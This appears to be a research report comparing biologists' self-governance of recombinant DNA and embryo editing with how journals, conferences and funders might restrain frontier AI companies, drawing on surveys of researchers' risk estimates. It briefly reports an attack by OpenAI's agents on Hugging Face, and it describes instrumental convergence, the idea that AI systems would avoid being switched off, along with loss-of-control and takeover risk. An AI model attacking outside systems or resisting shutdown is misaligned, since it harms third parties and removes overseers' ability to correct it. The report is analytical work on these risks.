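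In some places compliance was mandatory. The Cambridge ordinance applied to every laboratory in the city, including private ones. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the local rules around Boston allowed commercial biotechnology to operate there, and the area now has the densest cluster of such companies in the world. A company that met the local standard could tell its neighbours that it was following rules their own representatives had adopted. Federal law never imposed a similar requirement on companies, and NIH's guidelines still had a separate section headed "Voluntary Compliance" nearly two decades after the first version (Federal Register, 1994).

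### Why did NIH loosen the guidelines?

By 1982 most of the original restrictions were gone. NIH removed them in stages:

- In January 1979 revised guidelines took effect that exempted many experiments and reduced containment for others.
- In January 1980 NIH lowered the physical containment for some work with *E. coli* K12, the host in about 80% of studies. Many researchers no longer had to send NIH the details and had only to notify a local committee.
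- In November 1980 it lowered containment again and simplified notification further.
- In July 1981 it exempted research with K12 altogether.

In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar, and the biologist Allan Campbell proposed going further by turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The RAC eventually voted 17 to 3 for a milder plan, which kept the guidelines compulsory for institutions with NIH funding and required advance review of certain experiments.

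The official explanation for all this is that biologists had learned more. Fredrickson thought the guidelines needed revision within six months of their release because the molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who could have told them how unlikely K12 was to cause an epidemic. Biologists also discovered introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt the genes of higher organisms. Bacteria cannot remove them, so a bacterium that picked up a natural animal gene would usually fail to make the protein. Meanwhile, laboratories had cloned many genes without any known harm.

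Susan Wright gives commerce a larger role in *Molecular Politics* (1994), her history comparing American and British policy. She points to industry's influence and to fears of losing out to other countries. The British case is important to her because the committee there included trade union representatives of laboratory workers, and British policy differed from American policy between 1976 and 1978. After that, Britain loosened its controls too. Yi partly agrees with her, describing campaigns for deregulation and private ownership that gained strength together from the mid-1970s. He thinks they contributed both to the relaxation of the guidelines and to the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which encouraged universities to patent government-funded research.

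Several countries relaxed their rules on genetic engineering at about the same time. This doesn't show whether they did so because they feared foreign competition or because they had read the same scientific papers, since either would explain the timing.

Specialists at the Falmouth conference in June 1977 largely discounted the danger of a K12 epidemic. Genentech was then a year old and had made no product. New evidence and the impatience of academic biologists are enough to explain the first revision, although Fredrickson did meet drug companies while he was completing it. The later revisions came during what Wright calls the "cloning gold rush" of 1979 to 1982. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment reported in *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981) that Cetus, a company that Cohen advised, had reached a paper value of $250 million without a patent on an engineered organism. By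 then competition probably affected how fast NIH moved.

The decision could have been right even if its motive was commercial. Walters concludes that recombinant DNA research turned out to pose no unique dangers, and he estimates that Asilomar and the RAC together set the field back by two or three years at most. But it is worrying that the biologists who judged the risk were increasingly likely to gain from judging it to be low. The evidence supported them in this case, but if it had been ambiguous, outsiders would have found it hard to tell whether they had changed their minds because of the evidence or because they stood to gain.

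### The embryo-editing companies

No law stopped Genentech from entering genetic engineering. By contrast, the US ban on FDA review of embryo editing prevents companies from using it clinically, though it does not block privately funded laboratory research.

In May 2025, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing, the clearest recent statement from the profession. The first two are scientific societies, but the alliance represents industry. Its members mostly develop treatments that change a patient's body cells, so they had the same commercial reason for restraint as Edward Lanphier's company in 2015. A scandal over edited embryos would hurt them more than the companies that would profit from editing embryos.

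The call had no visible effect on the people it was meant to restrain. The following month, about 100 people met in Berkeley to discuss genetically modifying embryos, partly to prevent disease and partly to produce cleverer and stronger children. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that one aim was to get investors talking to companies. It identifies three start-ups that in 2025 were considering editing embryos for use in pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who edited embryos at Oregon Health & Science University before leaving to help start a company, told Undark that he had seen no sign of a push towards the clinic until then in his six years in the field.

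Preventive, in San Francisco, has the most known funding of the three. Its co-founder Lucas Harrington announced in October 2025 that he had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. Before starting the company, he had estimated that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand dollars. Gene therapies for people who are already ill routinely cost millions per patient, so the lower cost might appeal to investors. Bootstrap Bio has disclosed less about its finances.

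Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026. Cathy Tie, one of its founders, blamed a "co-founder conflict", so the closure should not be counted as a success for professional pressure. She soon launched Origin Genomics, which operates in New York at an address it keeps secret for security reasons.

Origin has gone further in public than the others. Tie showed NPR frozen embryos from couples with inherited diseases in their families. Her scientists extract stem cells from these embryos and test which gene editors can correct the mutations. They also use AI to help design editors, which they test on cells grown from adult skin and blood and on cells with a mutation that causes breast cancer. NPR calls the work very early. Tie says she wants only to prevent disease, and that it would be unethical not to pursue a technology that could do so safely.

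Some of Origin's money comes from people who hope to use the technique. One couple invested and also donated embryos. The woman has an inherited condition that fills the digestive system with growths likely to turn cancerous, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. Repeated rounds of IVF produced one embryo without the mutation, and she miscarried. A scientific society that asks for ten more years is asking a lot of people like them, who have no obligation to it.

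Scientists have criticised the companies sharply. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that he thinks their real business is improving babies. Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute said that Origin was giving people false hope and might make a mistake that set the field back. Tie has also drawn scrutiny because she was personally involved with He Jiankui after his release from prison, though she says he has no part in the company. She has still found investors and recruited scientists, and on 30 September 2026 the journal *Trends in Genetics* published her case for embryo editing.

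The law has affected her plans more, since she is gathering data partly to persuade Congress and foreign regulators to change it. None of the four companies is known to have started a pregnancy, in the United States or in a country with weaker rules.

### Mirror bacteria, before there was anything to sell

The dozens of scientists who warned about mirror bacteria in December 2024 acted much earlier. Nobody has made such an organism, and at the time nobody had a product that depended on making one. The scientists appealed to their colleagues and also asked funders to make clear that they would not pay for attempts to create mirror bacteria.

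Their position also left existing commercial interests alone. They did not object to individual mirror-image molecules, which are promising as medicines partly because the body's enzymes are slow to break them down. A company can keep developing such a drug without creating a living mirror cell.

Since then the response has mostly been meetings and recommendations. In February 2025, fifty years after the original conference, 300 people from six continents spent four days at Asilomar discussing the future of biotechnology, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Later that year UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life. It is unclear how many funders have made the scientists' request a written condition of their grants.

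A grant condition could work well here, because a mirror cell would take years of costly basic research and has no obvious customer. For the same reason, the case is weak evidence about whether self-governance would last when there are profits to be made. The scientists made a real sacrifice in giving up a research ambition, but no investor has yet lost money by respecting their wishes.

### What still worked

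The funder's rule weakened mainly because it covered a smaller share of research. NIH could still punish a university scientist, as it did Cline in 1981, but less of the research depended on public money. Walters cites NIH figures showing that federal spending on health research rose from $6.8 billion in 1986 to $13.4 billion in 1995, while industry's rose from $6.2 billion to $18.6 billion. Embryo editing is the extreme case, because NIH cannot fund it at all.

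Reputation still influenced, to some extent, scientists who wanted to remain academics. Yi records that Cohen, who was opposing new laws on recombinant DNA, avoided commercial ventures that might damage his credibility. He became an adviser to Cetus and did not join Genentech. Boyer founded a company and stayed at his university, though his friendship with Goodman suffered. A scientist could choose to go into business and accept that some colleagues would think less of him.

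Journals kept influence over companies that needed academic talent, because scientists who wanted to publish still had to satisfy editors. Genentech had to promise top scientists that they could publish freely, which the Office of Technology Assessment gives as one reason the company wanted strong patents. Other genetic engineering firms preferred trade secrecy, and journals had no such influence over companies that didn't submit papers.

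The scientists' written standards lasted better than their means of enforcing them. Organisations outside the profession had their own reasons to adopt the rules. Cambridge's council, which answered to voters, put the NIH guidelines into a city ordinance. Stanford, which was defending its patent, proposed to write them into its patent licences. Companies that needed permission to sell drugs used them when they wanted to show that they were being careful.

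## Could journals, conferences and funders stop a frontier AI project?

Biologists wrote their rules before many companies took up genetic engineering, whereas in AI the companies came first. By the time the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in 2023, companies were training nearly all the leading models and paying for the work themselves. To stop such a project, a journal, conference or funder would have to control something the company needed.

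### Who trains the leading models

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies working alone produced 87 of them, companies and universities together produced five, a university produced one, and other organisations produced two. OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The list comes from Epoch AI, a research group that picks models by hand because they advanced the state of the art, drew many citations or mattered historically. Many of these are not frontier models. Industry's share of frontier models is probably higher than its 92% share of the list, since companies produced the models that took the most computing to train.

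MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* summarises a 2023 *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. According to the summary, companies increasingly dominated the three things modern AI research needs most: computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Almost 70% of new AI doctoral graduates from North American universities went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004.

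The flow of new AI PhDs into industry has since levelled off. According to Stanford HAI, companies hired 280 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while the number who took academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. Industry's share fell from 77% to 65%. The idea of a brain drain from universities is therefore somewhat out of date for new graduates, though these figures leave out professors who move later.

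Universities have not caught up with companies in computing. Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity grew from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The computing power of public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year, while that of private clusters grew 2.7-fold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many supercomputers are open to remote users through cloud services, so a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it. A university group could in principle rent computing power this way, but few have the money. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing.

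Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after the first-quarter earnings. That covers far more than AI research, including Amazon's warehouses, all four companies' ordinary internet services, and many AI machines that will only run finished models for customers. In March 2026, the US Department of Energy invited bids for $293 million to apply AI to science under its Genesis Mission programme. Even if only 1% of the companies' spending went to frontier research, it would be about 25 times the amount offered in that call, which is only one part of public spending.

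The main American attempt to give academics more computing is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. It started as a pilot in 2024 and, by Allen and Taufer's count, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic computer science, awarded $35 million for a centre to run it. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* says the money is for up to five years of management and coordination, not for research or new machines. This public alternative to company computing relies partly on companies. NSF says it has more than 25 private-sector partners, and Government Executive (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them.

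### Why conferences have little to withhold

Rejecting a paper punishes researchers only if they need that particular journal. Even biology journals had limited power over Junjiu Huang, who found another publisher for his embryo-editing paper. AI researchers depend less on any single editor. Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI publications in computer science in 2024, including about 124,000 in journals and about 62,000 each in conference proceedings and online repositories. Journals matter somewhat less to frontier AI than these counts suggest, because researchers in machine learning, the branch that produces frontier models, send much of their best work to a few annual conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

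A conference's programme chairs usually serve for one year, so they cannot build up a policy over many years as a permanent editor could. They have a few months to collect volunteers' reviews of thousands of papers. Authors they reject can revise the paper and submit it to the next big conference within months. Many have already posted it online as a preprint, with a date that shows who was first. Colleagues can read, cite and build on the preprint, so its authors may have most of the credit they wanted before a conference rejects the paper.

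Biologists post preprints too, as the Columbia embryo-editing team did in 2026, so the difference is one of degree. But AI researchers have also shown they can do without a prestigious journal. In 2018 more than 3,000 of them pledged not to submit to, review for or edit for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, because the publisher would charge for access.

NeurIPS, a conference that drew about 26,000 people in 2025, made the field's best-known attempt at a journal norm. In 2020 it required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, covering ethical questions and possible consequences for society, good or bad. It also warned that it could reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality. Reviewers flagged ethically doubtful papers, and ethics experts examined those that were otherwise good enough to accept. The organisers reported rejecting four of more than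 9,000 submissions for ethical reasons.

The following year NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Authors now say whether they have discussed possible harms and also answer questions about data, reproducibility and the treatment of human participants. They may answer no and explain why. ICML has required an impact statement since 2024, but it supplies a stock sentence for authors who think no consequence needs special mention. An ethics reviewer can still catch a wrong such as the use of personal data without consent. But the process was not designed to decide whether anyone should have trained a model as capable as the one in the paper. The reviewer also sees the paper only after the developer has paid for the training and has the model.

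In *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022) doubt that a professional association could do better. Software engineers don't need a licence, and their main associations, the ACM and the IEEE, cannot stop them from practising. Corrêa and colleagues cite an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues gave ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and found no evidence that the ACM's code of ethics influenced the participants' decisions.

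Corrêa and colleagues compare AI with medicine, where a doctor who behaves badly can lose the right to practise. This comparison is only limited help in explaining recombinant DNA, because molecular biologists, like AI researchers, needed no licence to do their research. But most of those biologists depended on the same funder, and AI companies have no such shared funder.

### Selling a model without publishing it

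In 2019 OpenAI tried restricting publication without involving a journal. In February it announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce spam and false news or to impersonate others. It released the smallest version at once and larger ones in May and August, while its staff and outside researchers studied possible misuse. In November it released the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

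OpenAI published the paper on its own website and decided for itself when to release the model. The delay depended on nobody else building an equivalent model. In August, two little-known computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a copy of the full model, three months before OpenAI released the original. They had trained their copy with roughly $50,000 worth of free cloud computing.

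Staged release also differs from a moratorium. The biologists postponed experiments in 1974, whereas OpenAI had already trained GPT-2 and was only slowing other people's access to it. The company published its next model, GPT-3, in 2020. Holding back a paper or a model can keep a dangerous method from spreading, but it does not stop the developer from going further.

Secrecy later became commercially useful, and refusing to publish a paper is a weak threat against a company that would rather not describe its methods. Quartz reported that when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it gave no details of the training, citing both safety and "the competitive landscape". Other developers have also become more secretive. According to Stanford HAI, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it fully open source for only four. The average score on the Foundation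 Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to a Fudan University commentary on the same survey.

A company also doesn't need to publish a paper to make money. Developers offered 45 of the 95 models through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send a request to the developer's computers and receive the model's answer. Customers pay for the answers and can judge them by trying the model. The developer never has to hand over the model or reveal its size, training data or training method. A favourable peer review might help sales, but the developer can sell access without one.

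Biotechnology companies can also keep secrets from journals. But a drug regulator must approve a medicine before the company can sell it, and the regulator can demand evidence that the company would not give to a journal editor.

### What funders ask of AI researchers

Unlike a conference, a funder can act before the work starts. So far the big public funders have mostly applied their general research rules to AI. NSF asks applicants to explain how their project might benefit society, and it requires universities to train the students and young researchers it funds in responsible conduct. An ethics board must approve experiments on people. The European Union's Horizon Europe programme has applicants complete an ethics self-assessment that includes questions about AI.

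These rules mostly deal with honesty, the treatment of people and data, and a project's value to society. They do not set levels of precaution according to how capable a model might become. NIH's 1976 guidelines specified the kind of laboratory and strain of bacterium an experiment needed, but NSF gives computer science applicants no comparable instructions about how closely to guard a model or when to stop training it.

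Stanford's institute went further with its own grants. From 2020 it released seed money for AI projects only after applicants had described the risks to society and a panel from several disciplines had reviewed their plans for reducing them. In a survey after the first year, more than half the applicants said the process had influenced the design of their research. The panel could hold up the money until applicants had dealt with its concerns, which makes this a funder rule in the full sense, but it covers only one university's small grants.

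Philanthropic funders steer AI research largely by choosing what to pay for, but one of them once had direct influence over a frontier developer. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation concerned about risks from advanced AI, gave OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years. The funder's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Two years later OpenAI set up a profit-making arm to pay for more computing and staff, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. After that, losing a philanthropic grant would have made very little difference to OpenAI's finances.

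Grant conditions bind only those who accept the money, so a company that never applies for a grant is not bound by them. A company with a small public grant for a side project can return the money and carry on with everything else. NIH had the same problem with biotechnology firms in the late 1970s.

Inside universities, by contrast, funders' leverage may have grown. Allen and Taufer report that NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year and funded 19% of applications, down from 26%. They add that academics often need grants for promotion and may reasonably study what funders will support instead of what they themselves consider most important. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), industry funded 9% of the papers at leading AI conferences in 2022, down from 11% in 2020, and public and non-profit bodies were the main supporters of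 AI research. These figures may understate companies' role, since a company can pay a researcher's salary without also giving her a grant. Even so, if the public funders agreed on a rule, they could impose it on much of published AI research, though it would mostly bind people who could not train a frontier model anyway.

### A gene in 1977 and a model in 2026

We can compare a university biologist in 1977 who wants an NIH grant to clone a mouse gene in bacteria with an American company in 2026 that wants to train a frontier model.

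| | Biologist, 1977 | Company, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The scientists who review her application; her university's biohazards committee; NIH | The company's executives and, for a large enough commitment, its board |
| What others in the field can withhold | The grant, publication, and colleagues' help and good opinion | Publication, and colleagues' help and good opinion |
| What a refusal costs | Usually the project; if she defies it, perhaps later grants and her career | Some academic credit and perhaps some recruits |

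The biologist first applies to a panel of fellow scientists, who judge whether the project is worth doing and whether she has planned the right containment. If they turn her down, she has few other places to apply. Her university's committee must then confirm that her laboratory meets the required standard, and the university promises NIH in writing to follow the guidelines. She may also have to wait for NIH to certify a suitable strain, and in Cambridge she must obey the city's ordinance as well. Any of these bodies can delay her for months before she cuts any DNA.

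A biologist who went ahead regardless might lose research funds, as Martin Cline did, or face little penalty, as seems to have happened with the San Francisco insulin group. Either way, she would risk the funding for both her current project and her next one.

A frontier AI company gets its money from investors or customers. Its executives choose the size of the training run, perhaps after an internal review under the company's own safety framework. They need chips, electricity and a data centre, so a slow supplier or an unhelpful local authority may delay the project. But no panel of AI researchers reviews the plan, and American law does not require a licence to start.

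A company can start selling a frontier model the day training finishes. If NeurIPS rejects its paper, the company can post the paper on its own website. NSF has no grant to withdraw because the company never had one. If every journal, conference and public funder in the world cut ties with the company, some of its researchers would mind very much, and over several years it might struggle to recruit, but it would still have the model and its customers.

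Frontier developers depend on common suppliers. Stanford HAI attributes more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity to Nvidia's chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Together they could probably delay a training run as effectively as NIH could delay a cloning experiment. However, biologists had a large say in NIH's rules and grants, whereas AI researchers do not run Nvidia or TSMC, which both make their money by filling orders.

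The comparison is also slightly unfair to AI, because it sets a university researcher in one field against a company in the other. NIH could have asked a biologist at Genentech to comply with its rules, but could not have required it. The two fields have similar tools for controlling academics, since a university computer scientist in 2026 needs grants, papers and colleagues' good opinion much as the university biologist did. But academics did nearly all the leading work in recombinant DNA when the rules began, while companies do nearly all of it in frontier AI.

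### What companies still want from the research community

Academics still produce most AI publications, with 68% of the 2024 total compared with industry's 11%, according to Stanford HAI. Companies working alone produced 19 of the 100 most cited papers of 2022 but only six of the 100 most cited of 2024. Academic work could have become more influential, but the drop is probably at least partly because companies have stopped publishing their best results, given how much else they now withhold. The most recent papers are still accumulating citations, so the numbers may change.

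Research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, shows a similar division. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counts 4,851 papers from 611 academic institutions and 1,425 from 163 industrial ones, though Google and Microsoft each published more than any university. Joint papers by companies and universities at leading conferences have increased since 2017 and 2018, according to *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A company that upset the academic community could therefore lose co-authors.

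Frontier developers also use methods developed elsewhere. Allen and Taufer point out that academics short of computing power have often responded with ideas that others later scaled up. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI recently trained OLMo 3.1 Think, which has almost 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4. It matched Grok 4 on several tests because the institute carefully selected and cleaned the training data. A field could in theory restrain companies by keeping such methods to itself, but academics earn credit by publishing, and companies can read their papers. Cheaper methods also let more people train capable models, which makes any agreement to hold back harder to keep.

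Outside researchers also do much of the testing. A developer's claim that its model is safe is more convincing if independent scientists have checked it, so respected scientists could refuse to take part unless the company met their terms. But they need access to the model, and if it runs only on the developer's computers, the developer decides how much access they get. If the scientists refuse, the company can usually find other testers or publish only its own results.

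Researchers are harder to replace. The 288 new PhDs who joined companies in 2024 trained at universities, and many company researchers still want to publish their work. Seven Google DeepMind researchers, for example, wrote *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which describes science as an economy in which researchers compete for scarce resources and put in effort in return for "priority and reputation". A developer that forbade its staff to publish might lose some of them to a rival. Genentech had to promise scientists that they could publish in order to attract good ones. Conferences therefore have some influence over companies through the companies' researchers, if those researchers care enough to press their employer.

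How much employees care about publishing may depend on what else the company offers. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal vetting of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. Some staff objected, but the company went ahead. If NeurIPS banned a developer's papers over a reckless training run, the ban would mainly hurt the researchers who still want to publish and give their managers another reason to keep the work secret.

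## Is the AI research community too divided to agree on restraint?

A conference could ban a developer's papers over a reckless training run only if enough of its members agreed that the run was reckless, but AI researchers disagree about how dangerous their work is. The longest record of their opinions comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, who also wrote the 2015 study of Asilomar. The project has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016.

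### What the surveys measured

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey. The researchers contacted about 20,000 people who had published at five leading conferences or in one journal, and 2,778 replied, or about 15%. One group of 1,321 respondents estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a later study that adapted the wording. A minority gave very large numbers, which pulled the mean well above the median. The other respondents answered one of two similar questions, with medians of 5% and 10%.

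Many of the worried respondents were also hopeful. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of all respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists put the chance of something as bad as extinction at 5% or more.

The next survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, went out in December 2024, and the results appeared in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the extinction question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

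The survey also asked what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. Faster and slower each got 34%, and 29% chose the current pace. Support for a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9%. These answers are the most direct evidence that the field is divided about restraint, although they concern the general speed of progress rather than specific experiments. A biologist in 1974 could have wanted molecular biology to go faster and still agreed to put off two kinds of experiment.

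If nine in ten people ignore a survey, those who respond may be the most worried. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, since such people are unlikely to have taken part out of fear. But their answers were little more than guesses, which is a reason not to treat the median as a forecast. Self-selection can still matter. When organisers put nearly the same question to the audience at a public event at Harvard, the mean answer was 50.5% before the event began.

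Surveys probably underrepresent the people whose opinions matter most, researchers at frontier developers. These companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample, and Grace's team thinks the sample includes too few of their researchers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a panel of 272 specialists in AI risk, only nine of whom worked for a frontier developer. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, that panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe within five years at 10% if nobody adds safeguards, but it defined a catastrophe as anything that killed more than a million people or cost over $100 billion.

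The 2024 answers also predate the events of 2026, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, and almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development. This may be the same survey, with those who wanted to stop included in the total. Opinion may have moved towards caution, but even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

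### Different reasons for disagreeing

Some AI researchers reject the idea of an AI catastrophe almost entirely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of its probability ranging from below 0.01%, for Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for years, doesn't think large language models can lead to human-level intelligence. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 10%. He told the BBC that an AI system could do enormous damage without a body by manipulating people through conversation and designing computer and biological viruses.

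LeCun's reason concerns the method companies now use, so it would not rule out later halting work on a different, more capable kind of system. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, who fell into two broad groups, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from people who have never considered the main argument, though learning about it might not persuade them.

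People who accept the danger disagree about how near it is. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term". By November he thought there was a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) calls such a short timescale an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover, most of whom expect the extreme risks to be a few years away. Just over half of the researchers in the Cybernews survey thought AI would need a fundamental breakthrough to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual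 tasks.

Much of this dispute depends on what happens if AI systems take over AI research. Each improvement would give a company more and better automated researchers, but the remaining improvements would be harder to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the balance between these effects using *r*, the returns to research effort. After full automation, progress would fade if *r* were below 1, continue at the same rate if it were 1, and accelerate if it were above 1. The paper cites estimates from 1.2 to 1.9, drawn from historical data on three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

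But *r* might not stay there, and the need to test new methods might well prevent such an explosion. If the tests require ever more computing power as models grow, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce one. Nobody outside the companies has the evidence to settle this, whereas in the 1970s academic laboratories could test for themselves whether K12 was dangerous. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, concluded in November 2026 that AI progress at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, but according to Mother Jones, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary.

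A third group thinks talk of catastrophe distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply to the March 2023 pause letter. According to Blue and Hogan, they argued that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the software could do and drew attention away from the companies responsible for it. Other critics in this group point to surveillance, discrimination and poor working conditions. Lovely, in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, a Slovenian version of an MIT Technology Review article, notes that these critics also favour laws and regulation. They disagree with Hinton mainly about what to regulate first.

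Surveys partly support both sides of that quarrel. In December 2024, 83% of AI Impacts' respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with the wrong goals. In a survey of more than 4,000 researchers by Cian O'Donovan and colleagues (2025), only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. That survey had a response rate of 4%, and Grace considers its methods weaker than those of her AI Impacts survey. The two surveys are compatible, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about a harm that is already happening.

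Researchers who agree that the danger is serious and near may still doubt that a pause would help. Andrew Ng, who founded Google's deep learning team, objected to the 2023 letter, arguing that better models would help in fields such as education and health care and that only governments could make every team stop. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks the companies exaggerate the difficulty of coordinating and could stop on their own. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Irving puts the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, which he calls absurdly high, but stays at the company because he believes his work reduces the risk.

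AI researchers come closest to consensus in their support for more safety research. In 2016, 47% of surveyed researchers wanted the field to give safety a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported 68%, and in December 2024, 72% of AI Impacts' respondents wanted more safety research. The samples differ, but the trend is plausible. This is also easy to agree on, because researchers can support more safety work without giving up any of their own research.

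### Principles, letters and a paper

One early attempt to get AI researchers behind a joint statement took place at Asilomar, where biologists had once met to discuss limits on their own research. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held an invitation-only conference there, at which researchers, entrepreneurs and others worked on principles for developing AI. The institute kept the 23 that at least 90% of the participants supported. Thousands of people later signed them.

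The principles did not require anyone to stop an experiment. One called for AI to benefit as many people as possible, and another for a healthy exchange between researchers and policymakers. A third required strict safety and control measures for systems designed to improve themselves, but it did not specify the measures or who would impose them. Nine years later, according to Chan and colleagues, frontier developers are trying to automate their own research, and Anthropic reports that AI systems write over 80% of its approved code.

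Blue and Hogan argue that the institute's 2017 conference repeated the worst features of the 1975 meeting and added others. The public had no part in either. Publicly funded scientists led the 1975 meeting, but the people behind the 2017 conference were wealthy or worked for institutions with a financial stake in AI. The 1975 participants discussed laboratory hazards they understood, whereas many of the 2017 participants discussed the distant dangers of superintelligence. Blue and Hogan think this helped companies appear responsible while keeping control of the rules and avoiding questions about existing harm.

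They are probably right that the principles suited the industry, since a company could sign them and carry on as before. But their contrast with 1975 flatters the biologists, because Stanford had applied for its patent before the meeting. The institute probably did not set out to serve AI companies, since it later asked them to stop training their best models.

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open letter called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months while developers and outside experts agreed on safety rules. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. No leading developer announced a pause in response, and Musk launched a new AI company, xAI, that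 July.

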